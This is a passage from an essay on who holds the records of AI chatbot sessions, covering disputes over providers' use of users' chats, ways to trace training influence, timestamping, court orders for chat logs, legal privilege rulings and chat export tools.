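Anthropic's technical report gives Mestre's reading some support. The agents ran the search without human intervention, but human researchers then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Scientists who steer an analysis can bring in things they have heard, and another biologist, Seth Shipman, told The New York Times that many in the field knew about these systems. This makes Mestre's reading possible but doesn't show that it is correct. Mestre decided to stop using Claude anyway,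 according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

### Five routes

Both disputes became confusing partly because people used the question "did they use our data?" to cover several different events. A student's hypothesis could reach someone else's paper by at least five routes.

| Route | What would happen to the student's idea | Evidence that would help | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Someone at the provider, or an AI agent it runs, reads the chat | Complete access logs | The provider |
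| Training | A later model learns from the chat and suggests the idea to a rival | A list of the training data; a comparison model trained without the chat | The provider |
| Aggregate analysis | The provider's statistics show more biologists asking about seedlings and fungi | Records of each analysis and who saw it | The provider |
| Rumour | The labmate mentions the idea at a conference | Emails, messages and witnesses | Many people |
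| Independent discovery | A rival works it out from published papers | The rival's dated notes, prompts and reading | The rival |

If an outside laboratory publishes the hypothesis, the student can ask both the laboratory and the provider for evidence. When the provider is the rival, as it was in both disputes, it holds nearly everything in the last column.

Several routes can also operate together. OpenAI says a rumour started its effort, which explains the timing well, though the mathematics may have another explanation. Willison compares this with computer security, where news that a program has an undisclosed flaw can be enough for someone to send agents to find it. Knowing that a problem has a solution makes it more attractive to spend money looking for one, and OpenAI put the cost of its proof in the millions of dollars. No rule about session data would have prevented this, because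 Buckmaster and Alpöge could have set off the same race even if they had done all their work on paper.

In the enzyme dispute, independent discovery is easier to believe than for most ideas, because anyone who searched the DNA data could have found the pattern. Anthropic also accepts that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme. Independent discovery is harder to believe for the student's hypothesis, because the greenhouse results are not in a public database.

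Aggregate analysis, which looks for patterns across many chats without anyone necessarily reading them, has received less attention than the other routes. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a short description of each group, leaving out private details. The system drops groups that come from too few users. One student's idea about one family of fungi would therefore not appear in the results, but a sudden rise in questions about drought recovery from several hundred biologists probably would.

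A company could learn from a pattern like that which problems researchers consider promising, or which ones its models have started to solve, without seeing anybody's solution. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic chose its research this way in September. But a promise not to look at "specific user data" wouldn't rule that out, and neither would an opt-out that covers only training.

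### Testing for independent discovery

A match between two ideas is good evidence of copying only if the match would be unlikely without copying. The student could estimate how unlikely by giving the opening question, without the greenhouse results, to a model whose training ended before the forty messages were written.

Suppose that in 100 fresh chats the older model suggests soil fungi 30 times and names the student's particular family of fungi once. It would not be surprising if a rival published the general idea, but naming the particular family would be stronger evidence that the idea came from the student's chat. Suppose also that a newer model names the family in 5 of 100 chats if it has learned from the student's chat, and in 1 of 100 if it hasn't. The model is then five times as likely to suggest the family to a rival if it learned from the chat. But if the student had put the chance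 of that at only 1% beforehand, such a suggestion would raise the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5%.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared good ideas, because a rival has no reason to arrive at the same mistake independently. Mapmakers have used invented streets to catch copyists. If the labmate had accidentally swapped two trays in the measurements, and a rival's paper reported the same impossible result, the student would have a serious complaint.

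OpenAI could run the older-model test for Navier–Stokes. It would need a model whose training data ended before Buckmaster and Alpöge began, the same prompts and a lot of computing power. If that model also found the proof, the drafts evidently weren't necessary. Failure would be much weaker evidence that they were, because older models are also worse at mathematics.

The 2.7 million messages the agents sent while working on Navier–Stokes might be more informative. They could show when the winning group adopted its approach and whether it had just read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used, and later the proof. The prompts would help show whether a person had passed on a hint, but not what the model had already learned in training.

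Comparing the finished proofs has a similar limit. Two proofs that share an odd intermediate step probably have a common source, but two very different proofs could also have started from the same hint. A hint as short as "try it with an outside force" can save months of work and leave no trace in the final text.

### Training-data attribution

Researchers use training-data attribution to estimate how much a particular training example affected a model's answer. In principle, this means comparing the real model with one trained on everything except that example. In the earlier illustration with a single parameter, the chat's influence was 0.9, the difference between 9.9 and 9. Retraining a leading model for every chat is too expensive, so practical methods approximate this comparison.

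The best-known approximation uses influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). It roughly works like this:

1. Choose an answer, such as the paragraph that suggests fungi.
2. Calculate which small changes to the parameters would make the model more likely to produce it.
3. Calculate how each training example pushed the parameters.
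4. Rank the examples by how far they pushed in the direction that favours the answer, with a correction for how the parameters interact.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues applied this to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential examples often shared the answer's theme rather than its wording. That is encouraging for tracing ideas, because a rival's chatbot would probably not repeat the student's sentences. But an example's influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases, so the methods (or the models) can also be sensitive to wording.

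Attribution seems to work better for facts than for reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues tested models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems they usually didn't, and the models seemed to draw on many documents that showed how to solve similar problems. A model that proposes soil fungi is probably doing something between recall and reasoning. It may draw a little on each of thousands of papers about plants and fungi, so the influence of a single chat would be hard to pick out.

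Searching for matching text is much simpler. *OLMoTrace* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between an answer from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models and the trillions of words in that model's training data. It wouldn't find the same hypothesis in different words, and a match doesn't prove that the model got the sentence from that document.

The institute can offer this because it publishes its training data. A provider that trained on private chats couldn't do the same without exposing them. It could instead let users search only for their own text, or pay an outside auditor to run the search, which would answer a complaint like Buckmaster's better than a press statement.

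De-identification protects users' privacy from anyone who sees the training data, but it also prevents a provider from looking up a name to check whether that person's chats were included. This may be why OpenAI initially said that it couldn't rule out de-identified data. A provider could still search for distinctive sentences from the drafts if it kept the training set and the researchers supplied the text, but this would be unreliable if the chats were rewritten before training.

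### Membership tests

Users can try to find out from the outside whether a model was trained on a particular text by running a membership test, usually called a membership inference attack. Training makes text like the examples more probable, so if a model assigns the student's message an unusually high probability, the message may have been in its training data.

A model can predict some text well even if it never trained on it, which makes it hard to tell whether a text was in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) tried several tests for this on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. The models had trained on each text only about once, among a huge number of others, and the texts left out of training often looked much like those included.

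A stronger kind of test trains many comparison models, some with the text and some without it. Hayes and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In realistic settings, the tests scored below 0.7 on a measure called AUC, which means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, they picked out the training text less than 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Few students could afford to train the comparison models, and 70% accuracy would not justify an accusation.

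Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). An outsider can't measure how often a test gives false alarms, because that requires knowing how the same model would behave if it hadn't been trained on the text. They recommend planting a random marker instead. The student could generate 1,000 random strings of letters, pick one at random and put it in the chat. If the chat wasn't used in training, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that a later model would assign that string a higher probability than the other 999.

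This method is statistically sound, but one marker in one chat would probably leave no detectable trace. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences even after repeating them 100 times. Longer sequences, repeated many more times, gave an AUC of 0.75. A provider's filters might also remove a meaningless string before training. To run the test, a user also needs the model's probabilities, which many providers show only in part or not at all.

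A positive result would show that the provider trained on the chat, but not that the model learned the hypothesis from it or passed the hypothesis to the rival. Similarly, even if Buckmaster proved that a model had trained on all his drafts, he still wouldn't know whether they contributed to OpenAI's proof.

### Independent logs

Training is only one of the five routes, and no test on a model can show whether an employee read a chat. Finding that out requires a log of who opened the chat and when. Some cloud companies already give business customers such logs. For example, Google's Access Transparency service records when and why Google's staff access a customer's content. The student's personal account has no similar log.

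A log is more convincing when the company it might embarrass can't rewrite it unnoticed. To make changes detectable, each entry can include a short code that software computes from the previous entry. If anyone later alters or deletes an entry, the codes no longer match, and an outside party who has kept a recent code can detect the change. Browser makers rely on a related design, Certificate Transparency, to catch organisations that issue false security certificates for websites.

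However, a log of this kind proves only that nobody has changed its entries. It would look intact even if an engineer had read chats through a tool that writes no entry. Customers may be able to track access better if they hold the data themselves. When Anthropic keeps the records it needs for safety monitoring in a business customer's own cloud storage, the customer could presumably log access to that storage, but not to the messages while Anthropic's software reads them.

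Users can also log a session on their own side with a program that saves every message and reply. The log would be good evidence of what the student sent and received, but it would not show what happened to the messages afterwards, which is what Buckmaster wanted to know.

### Provenance standards

Logs from different programs are hard to combine unless they describe events in the same way. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published one for this purpose in 2013, called PROV. It describes everything in terms of entities (such as a document), activities (such as a chat) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). The student's session might include these statements:

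- The chat *used* the draft chapter.
- The chat *generated* the fungi paragraph.
- The final hypothesis *was derived from* the fungi paragraph and the measurements.
- The measurements *were attributed to* the labmate.

With records like these, a program could work backwards from the hypothesis and find that it depends on the labmate's data, even if the student had forgotten using it. That would be useful in a dispute over credit within the laboratory. But PROV is a vocabulary, and it doesn't stop people from writing false statements. The records would also lack any source that nobody entered, such as a talk the student half remembers from two years ago.

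C2PA is a standard from a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program that follows it attaches a statement about how it made a file, together with a code computed from the file's contents, and signs both. Anyone can then check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. OpenAI attaches these signed statements to images that ChatGPT generates.

If providers signed exported chats in this way, the student could prove that a transcript came from the provider's system and that nobody had edited it. Without a signature, people could suspect the student of adding the clever parts later. But the standard's developers designed it mainly for images, video and audio, and people who copy a paragraph into an email normally don't copy the credentials with it. The signature also shows only where the statement came from. A provider could truthfully sign "our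 model generated this paragraph" without knowing which training documents had shaped it.

### Timestamping a transcript

The student can still prove, without the provider's help, that the transcript existed by a certain date. Scientists have long wanted to prove when they had an idea without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he rearranged them into *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs.

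The modern version uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added to the end, the hash begins with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown long text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

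Suppose the student finishes the forty messages on 3 March:

1. The student exports the chat and saves the file. It is important to keep this exact file, because a later export might differ slightly and have a completely different hash.
2. A program on the student's laptop computes the hash. Suppose it begins with 4c19e0.
3. The student sends only the hash to a timestamping service, so the service never sees the hypothesis.
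4. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it.
5. On 10 November a rival publishes the same hypothesis. The student shows a journal editor the file and the signed timestamp.
6. The editor computes the file's hash, which again begins with 4c19e0 and matches to the last character, and checks the service's signature.

The editor now has good reason to believe the file existed by 3 March, eight months before the rival's paper, provided the service is trustworthy. In the European Union, some services meet a legal standard that makes courts presume the date is correct. Other services put hashes in a public record that many people copy, to avoid relying on a single company. From the 1990s, one company published its hashes in the classified section of The New York Times.

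The student should hash the whole transcript rather than a single sentence. A rival who saw the hash of a sentence like "Fungi of the family X help seedlings recover from drought" could try every known family until one matched. Nobody could guess forty messages, and adding a long random string would protect even a short note.

The timestamp doesn't show who thought of the idea. The student could have copied it from the labmate on 2 March, or written a fake transcript in which the student suggests fungi and the model only agrees. A signature from the provider would prevent the forgery but not the copying. The student could also have timestamped twenty transcripts with twenty different explanations and shown the editor only the correct one. The timestamp gives only the latest date by which the file existed, so it doesn't rule out an earlier record of the idea, and the rival may have a notebook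 from January.

A timestamp also can't show that nobody else saw the text. The provider had each message as soon as the student sent it, before there was a finished transcript to hash. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have proved that they had their result in August by timestamping every draft they put into Codex. But OpenAI already recognises their priority on that result, and the timestamps would not have shown whether a model had learned from the drafts.

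## What users lose when only the provider keeps the record

Suppose the student never exports the chat, and a year later a thesis examiner asks why larger seeds couldn't explain the faster recovery. If the student remembers the hypothesis but not the argument, they have to open the provider's app and hope the forty messages are still there. Epistemic dependence means relying on another party for reasons or evidence that one can't check or reproduce. This is often sensible, so the student needs to know when it isn't.

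### When it makes sense to rely on other people's reasons

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having examined the evidence. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that such beliefs can be rational because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, such as whether the expert carried out a proper inquiry, and add nothing to the evidence about smoking itself.

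Hardwig thought this held even when the layperson couldn't do the research, judge it or understand it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists depend on one another too. Hardwig described a physics article with 99 authors, whose teams searched more than two million photographs and found 47 of the events they were looking for. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

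But a layperson can defer to an expert only if they can find one who has done the inquiry, and they may have to suspend judgement if the experts disagree. They can also reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, is hiding a mistake or has an interest in the outcome. Asking a second expert about the first only lengthens the chain of trust, which has to end with somebody who has the evidence. The physicists could trust each other's numbers because someone had looked at the photographs.

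In Hardwig's view, bias matters less between colleagues because they can test an argument themselves instead of having to trust the person who makes it.

### Relying on one's own past reasoning

The same formula can describe one person at two different times. A year later, the student has good reasons to believe that they had good reasons for rejecting seed size. They can check the argument for mistakes, as a colleague would, only if they can still open the chat. Otherwise they are more like a layperson, and have to trust that their earlier self was careful.

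The provider's place in this chain is unusual because the student relies on it to keep the record, not for expertise about seedlings. The student therefore needs reasons to believe that the record is complete, unaltered and likely to last. A provider's history of looking after chats is some evidence of this, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute with the provider itself, such as Buckmaster's, because the company then has an interest in what its records show.

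Without the record, the student could lose any of these:

- The conclusion. The student can't remember which family of fungi the measurements pointed to.
- The justification. The student remembers the family, but not why the other explanations failed.
- The ability to show how they got there. The student remembers everything, but can't prove to the examiner or the labmate who contributed what.

The conclusion is usually the easiest of these to keep, since it fits in a sentence and probably appears in the thesis. The student can often rebuild the justification by weighing more seeds and going through the greenhouse data again, though this takes time. Proof of how the session went is much harder to replace, because a reconstruction shows only what the student now thinks happened. A Chinese user who had reconstructed his image-making process lost in court for this reason.

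Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, treats leaving others to gather information as an epistemic problem only if it makes people worse at acquiring true beliefs. By that standard, a student who remembers the right family of fungi has lost nothing so far. This standard seems too narrow for research, where people are expected to give reasons and a student who can't remember the reasons may not notice when new evidence undermines them.

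### Two years of deleted chats

Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, described a much larger loss in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Slashdot's *When Two Years of Academic Work Vanished With a Single Click*, he paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and used it daily to draft grant applications, revise publications and prepare teaching materials and exams. In August 2025 he temporarily switched off the "data consent" option to see whether all of ChatGPT's functions would still be available. IFLScience's *Scientist Loses Two Years Of Work After Clicking The Wrong Button* quotes him as saying that "all of my chats were permanently deleted and the project folders were emptied". He saw no warning and found no way to undo the deletion.

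According to unwire.hk (2026), OpenAI replied that it can't recover deleted chats. It disputed the claim that there had been no warning, pointing out that ChatGPT asks users to confirm before permanently deleting a conversation. It also advised people to keep their own backups of professional work.

These accounts don't quite match. OpenAI described what happens when someone deletes a chat, while Bucher said he had changed a training setting, which normally doesn't delete existing chats. A software fault, a confusing menu or a click he didn't remember could each explain the difference. OpenAI's logs might show which it was, but users don't have a copy.

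Bucher had saved some of the material elsewhere, and a funder presumably still has any application he submitted. So he probably kept many of the finished results and lost more of the drafts and reasoning behind them. His description of the chats as "intellectual scaffolding" for future work fits this reading.

OpenAI may have kept a copy of Bucher's chats. In August 2025 it was still under the New York court's order to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. If that order covered his German account, the company was storing his chats for a lawsuit while he couldn't get them back. His experience shows that a user can lose access to chats the provider may still hold, though one professor's case doesn't show how often chats disappear.

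### Memory entries as a substitute for the chat

A user who has had a loss like Bucher's, or who finds forty messages tedious to reread, might rely on ChatGPT's memory entries instead. These entries don't change the transcript, but a user who treats them as the record will get a different account of what happened.

Dash and colleagues, who found that users had asked for very few of these entries, also tested how faithful the entries were. Their headline figure, that 84% are directly grounded in what the user wrote, measures shared words rather than accuracy. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memory entries. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47%.

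Word overlap between an entry and the chat is a poor test of the entry's accuracy. "The student thinks larger seeds explain the recovery" could use only words from the student's chat and still state the opposite of what the student concluded. If earlier entries count as part of the history, a mistake also looks well supported once ChatGPT has repeated it.

In a more useful test, the researchers asked a language model, GPT-4o, to rate how well each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and mostly agreed. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

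The weak and unsupported entries total about 185 out of 2,050, an average of nearly three for each of the 65 people with entries. Some of these entries may be accurate, because GPT-4o couldn't see the files users had uploaded. Most entries seem faithful, but there are enough exceptions that nobody should cite one as evidence of what a user said.

For the student, omissions are a bigger problem than errors, and neither test looked for them. An entry saying that the student suspects soil fungi would get full marks even if it left out both rejected explanations and the labmate's measurements, which justify the suspicion. ChatGPT also seems to record people's aims more than their findings. Of the entries with psychological content, 73% recorded something the user wanted and only 7% something the user knew or had learned. That suits a feature meant to personalise answers, but it makes the entries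 a poor research archive.

### Retired models and missing prompts

Even with the full transcript, the student may not be able to run the session again, because providers regularly withdraw old models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they complained. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026. Anthropic has promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't mean customers will be able to use them.

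This hardly affects the case for the hypothesis, since anyone can test soil fungi in a greenhouse without a chatbot. Rerunning the chat wouldn't prove much about the original session, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

The provider's sole control matters more when the question is about the model. For example, the student's test for independent discovery needs an older model. Once the provider withdraws that model, only the provider can run the test, and the provider may be the one the student suspects.

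If the user relied on the model's judgement, a missing model or prompt can also weaken the justification itself. This has become an issue in the Conservation Law Foundation's lawsuit against Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. The foundation's expert witness was Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that her research assistant used GPT-4o to filter documents for her to read. She testified that she had used AI "as a sieve".

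In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts. The law firm Dechert believes this was the first federal decision to require an expert to disclose prompts. The group objected that the order demanded material that didn't exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. It had already told Shell that nobody had stored the experimental prompts. In November a district judge upheld the order, reasoning that prompts which determine what an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions. The group has until 18 December to comply.

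Oreskes still has her conclusions, and the documents she read may support them well. But Shell can't check whether the model left out documents that would have helped Shell's case. In Hardwig's terms, the chain of trust should end with someone who knows how the model selected the documents, but without a complete set of prompts, there may be no such person.

No provider caused this loss, though. The assistant worked in a private Microsoft cloud environment. An ordinary chatbot account would probably have saved the prompts automatically.

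### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

Users who keep their own copy of a session can still lose control over who reads it. Courts can order the provider to hand over stored chats, even in cases that don't involve the users who wrote them.

The New York Times and others who sued OpenAI over copyright wanted to see how ChatGPT used their work. They first asked for 120 million chat logs, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed to search those and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, reasoning that even unrelated chats could bear on its fair use defence.

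District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He thought the sample size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs protected users well enough. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein considered chats different because users had given them to the company voluntarily. He reviewed Wang's rulings only for error and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

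OpenAI had tens of billions of logs, so any particular chat was unlikely to be in the sample. If a company picked 20 million chats at random from 20 billion, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, but a regular user with 500 chats would have about a 39% chance that at least one was included. Removing names would protect most of those people reasonably well, but it wouldn't hide an unpublished hypothesis. The restrictions on the lawyers should still stop them from passing it to a rival laboratory.

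The users weren't parties to the case, so OpenAI had to do most of the arguing for their privacy while also defending itself. Its proposal to search the logs first would have exposed far fewer chats, and would also have let OpenAI decide which evidence the plaintiffs saw. Because the proposal served both the users' privacy and OpenAI's defense, it's hard to tell how much OpenAI was acting for its users.

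### Chats and legal privilege

Courts can also seek a particular person's chats. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes The Washington Post's description of chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". The best-known ruling concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to work out possible defences and later shared the results with his lawyers. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

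Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communication between clients and lawyers. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) disagreed. Claude isn't a lawyer, and sending the documents to a lawyer afterwards didn't make them privileged. Heppner also couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect chats, train on them and disclose them to others, including government regulators. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. Rakoff thought that if they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

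The point about training seems weaker than the point about disclosure, because Rakoff cited a policy from February 2025, when Anthropic didn't yet train on consumer chats by default. An opponent of the student could still argue that the fungi hypothesis was never a trade secret by citing Rakoff's view that users of a personal account have no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, though trade secret law applies a somewhat different test.

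Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. The same month, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a woman without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The court called AI systems "tools, not persons", according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, and held that using one isn't the same as showing one's work to an opponent. It warned that any other rule would "nullify work product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment", as Kilpatrick's *Recent Decisions Spark Questions on Generative AI, Privilege, and Privacy Expectations* reports.

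The rulings conflict less than they seem to. People can lose attorney-client privilege by telling almost any outsider, but they generally lose work product protection only by disclosing material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it. The federal rule for civil cases also covers material prepared by the parties themselves, so it can cover someone acting as their own lawyer. Heppner, by contrast, was in a criminal case and had lawyers, and Rakoff thought work product protection existed to protect lawyers' thinking.

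*Morgan v. V2X*, a March decision from Colorado, also involved a plaintiff without a lawyer, so the law is still unclear for the most common business situation, where someone with a lawyer uses an account with a confidentiality clause. National Law Review argues that *Heppner* depended on the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, so changing either could change the result. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *AI Work Product Protection for Unrepresented Individuals, Not for Lawyers* reads the February decisions more cautiously, as protecting, at most, people who represent themselves.

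*Heppner* gives only limited support to the case for user custody. The FBI took the documents from Heppner's home, so holding his own copies didn't protect him and may have made the search easier. Custody would reduce a user's exposure only if the provider also stopped keeping a readable copy, and even then a court could order the user to hand over theirs.

### The case that this is an ordinary storage problem

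These risks are arguably not new. People have always lost the only copy of something, and a cloud storage company can also close an account, delete a file by mistake or receive a court order. Perkins Coie points out that notes a client makes without a lawyer's direction don't count as work product, whether they are written by hand or with AI.

Some of Bucher's critics thought he should have known better. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* notes that ChatGPT has a backup function, which he apparently hadn't used. A writer in Times Higher Education found it contradictory to distrust a chatbot's answers and still make it the only store for two years of work. Keeping another copy is obviously good advice, but there is little contradiction, because a system can invent facts and still save text reliably.

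Most people also keep poor records of their own thinking. If the student had discussed the seedlings with a colleague over lunch, neither would have written down why they rejected the first two explanations, and by the following year both might have forgotten. The chatbot saved the whole argument without any effort from the student, so provider storage is a large improvement over an unrecorded conversation.

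The provider's copy also protects against personal accidents. If a thief takes the student's laptop, the chat is still on the provider's servers. Suppose, for illustration, that the student has a 5% chance of losing a local copy in a given year and the provider has a 1% chance of losing its own. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05%. On these figures, the student is safer with only the provider's copy than with only a local one, and much safer with both.

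This is a strong argument for letting providers store chats, and it also supports giving the student a copy rather than leaving the provider with the only one. The calculation also assumes the accidents are independent. If the student's copy is a folder that automatically syncs with the provider's, one mistaken deletion could erase both.

### How a session differs from a stored document

The provider's record of AI sessions resembles ordinary stored data in how deletion and court orders apply to it, but less so in what it contains and what the provider does with it.

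| | Paper notebook | Document in cloud storage | Chatbot session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Usually the owner | Usually the owner and colleagues | The user and a model |
| Can the company lose or delete it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a court demand it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the company make its own notes from it? | No | Sometimes, through AI features | Often, as memory entries |
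| Can someone repeat the process behind it? | Often | Often | Only while the same model is available, and then not exactly |

If the student loses an ordinary document, they still have at least some memory of working it out, because they wrote every sentence. In a chat, the model may have supplied reasons that the student read once, accepted and never had to reconstruct. Zindulka and colleagues also found that people are bad at remembering which ideas came from an AI. The student might therefore lose a justification they never fully held in mind, and later be confident but wrong about where it came from.

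Rakoff rejected the comparison with cloud word processors as a basis for privilege, partly because using a word processor isn't automatically privileged either. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends his ruling, and its title points to a broader distinction. Unlike a word processor, a chatbot asks questions and answers back. Whatever this means for privilege, it makes a session more revealing than most documents, because people mention doubts and bad first guesses in a conversation that they would leave out of a draft.

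The provider also has interests that a company that only stores files does not, since it may train on the chat, summarise it for its own product or compete with the person who wrote it. Hardwig's layperson could ask a second expert whether the first was biased, but a student who doubts the provider's version of a session can't check it unless another copy exists. Even with a complete copy of the visible chat, the student would depend on the provider for the model's hidden reasoning and for any log of who had opened the conversation.

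## What it would take for users to hold their own records

Most large providers already let the student download the forty messages, but a download alone does not give users full custody of their sessions. Full custody has six requirements, most of which the student can test at home.

| Requirement | A test the student could run |
|---|---|
| Complete copy | Find all forty messages, the uploaded draft and any memory entries about the seedlings |
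| Readable format | Open the file without an account or an internet connection, and search it for "fungi" |
| Order and timestamps | Show from the file alone that the student rejected seed size before the model suggested fungi |
| Working deletion | Delete the chat, then ask in a new one what the chatbot knows about the two greenhouses |
| Control over reuse | List everyone who may still read the chat or train on it, and stop each of them |
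| Ability to continue elsewhere | Load the record into another service and send message forty-one |

The deletion test can only reveal failures. If the chatbot can still describe the greenhouses, some data has survived, but a blank answer doesn't prove that the provider has erased everything. Asking about fungi would be a worse test, because the model might suggest them again without any saved data. The student can't fully test control over reuse, because it depends on what happens inside the company.

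### What current exports contain

The table compares the download tools, based on OpenAI's help pages, Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* and Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard*.

| Service | What arrives | Uploaded files | How often | Work and university accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A viewer that runs in the browser, plus data files | Included | One request at a time | None for businesses; universities can allow it |
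| Claude | Chats, account data and voice recordings | Left out | One request at a time | If the organisation's owner allows it |
| Gemini | A log of the user's activity | Included | Once or on a schedule | If the administrator allows it |
| Copilot | A plain table | Not mentioned | One request at a time | Not through this tool |

ChatGPT's export is the easiest to read. The student can use its viewer to search the chats and preview files on their own computer without uploading anything. If the student requests the export from the settings menu, the download link expires after 24 hours. Claude's link also expires after 24 hours and may work only once.

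The order of messages can be hard to recover from an exported file. Portable AI Memory, a project developing a common format for such records, has documented several providers' files. Its *OpenAI / ChatGPT* describes each conversation as a branching structure. If the student edits a message and gets a new answer, the chat splits at that point, and a program that reads the file straight through could mistake an abandoned answer for one the student used. In Gemini's export, according to the project's *Google / Gemini*, each entry is a single exchange with a time and a link, so a program has to group the entries by conversation and sort them. The project's *Microsoft / Copilot* shows a table with columns for the conversation, time, author and message, which is crude but hard to misread.

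People with university accounts may be unable to export their records. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* explains that export is off by default and unavailable to any university that has set a region for storing its data. OpenAI also advises people to export before they merge a personal account into an organisation's workspace, because they may not be able to afterwards.

### What is usually missing

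The forty messages will normally be in the export, but the model's full hidden reasoning won't be. The student has a weak claim to that reasoning, so leaving it out matters less than failing to say that it was left out. Providers could list what each export omits, so that a thesis examiner could tell a complete record from a partial one.

Derived profiles are a larger gap. The memory summary may be incomplete, and OpenAI says the list of sources under a personalised answer may not show everything that shaped it. So to remove a remembered fact completely, the student may have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the chats, the file library and any connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete it.

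An export can also separate messages from the files they refer to. Claude's export leaves out the original uploads, so it might include a message about "the second table in my draft" but not the table. The student still has the draft, but perhaps only a later version with corrected measurements. A hash of each uploaded file would show which version the student uploaded, but it wouldn't identify the labmate's figures in the chapter, because the student never told the provider whose they were.

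An export can contain more than the user saw. Google's *Export Gemini data*, about an export tool for organisations, says that Gemini writes three draft answers to each prompt and normally shows the user one. The export includes all three. If an unseen draft named the right family of fungi, someone reading the file later could wrongly conclude that the student had taken the idea from that draft.

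### Moving a record to another service

Until recently, an exported chat was little more than an archive. In March, Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch* that people could import their ChatGPT or Claude history into Gemini and continue old conversations there. This is the closest any of these tools comes to passing the last test in the table. OpenAI doesn't offer this even between accounts belonging to the same person. According to its *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, the student can upload the old file to a new chat as reference material, but this won't recreate the separate conversations or move memories and settings.

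However, Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says that Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models. A student who had opted out of training at OpenAI could therefore give Google the same messages for training without realizing it, because the opt-out doesn't carry over with the file.

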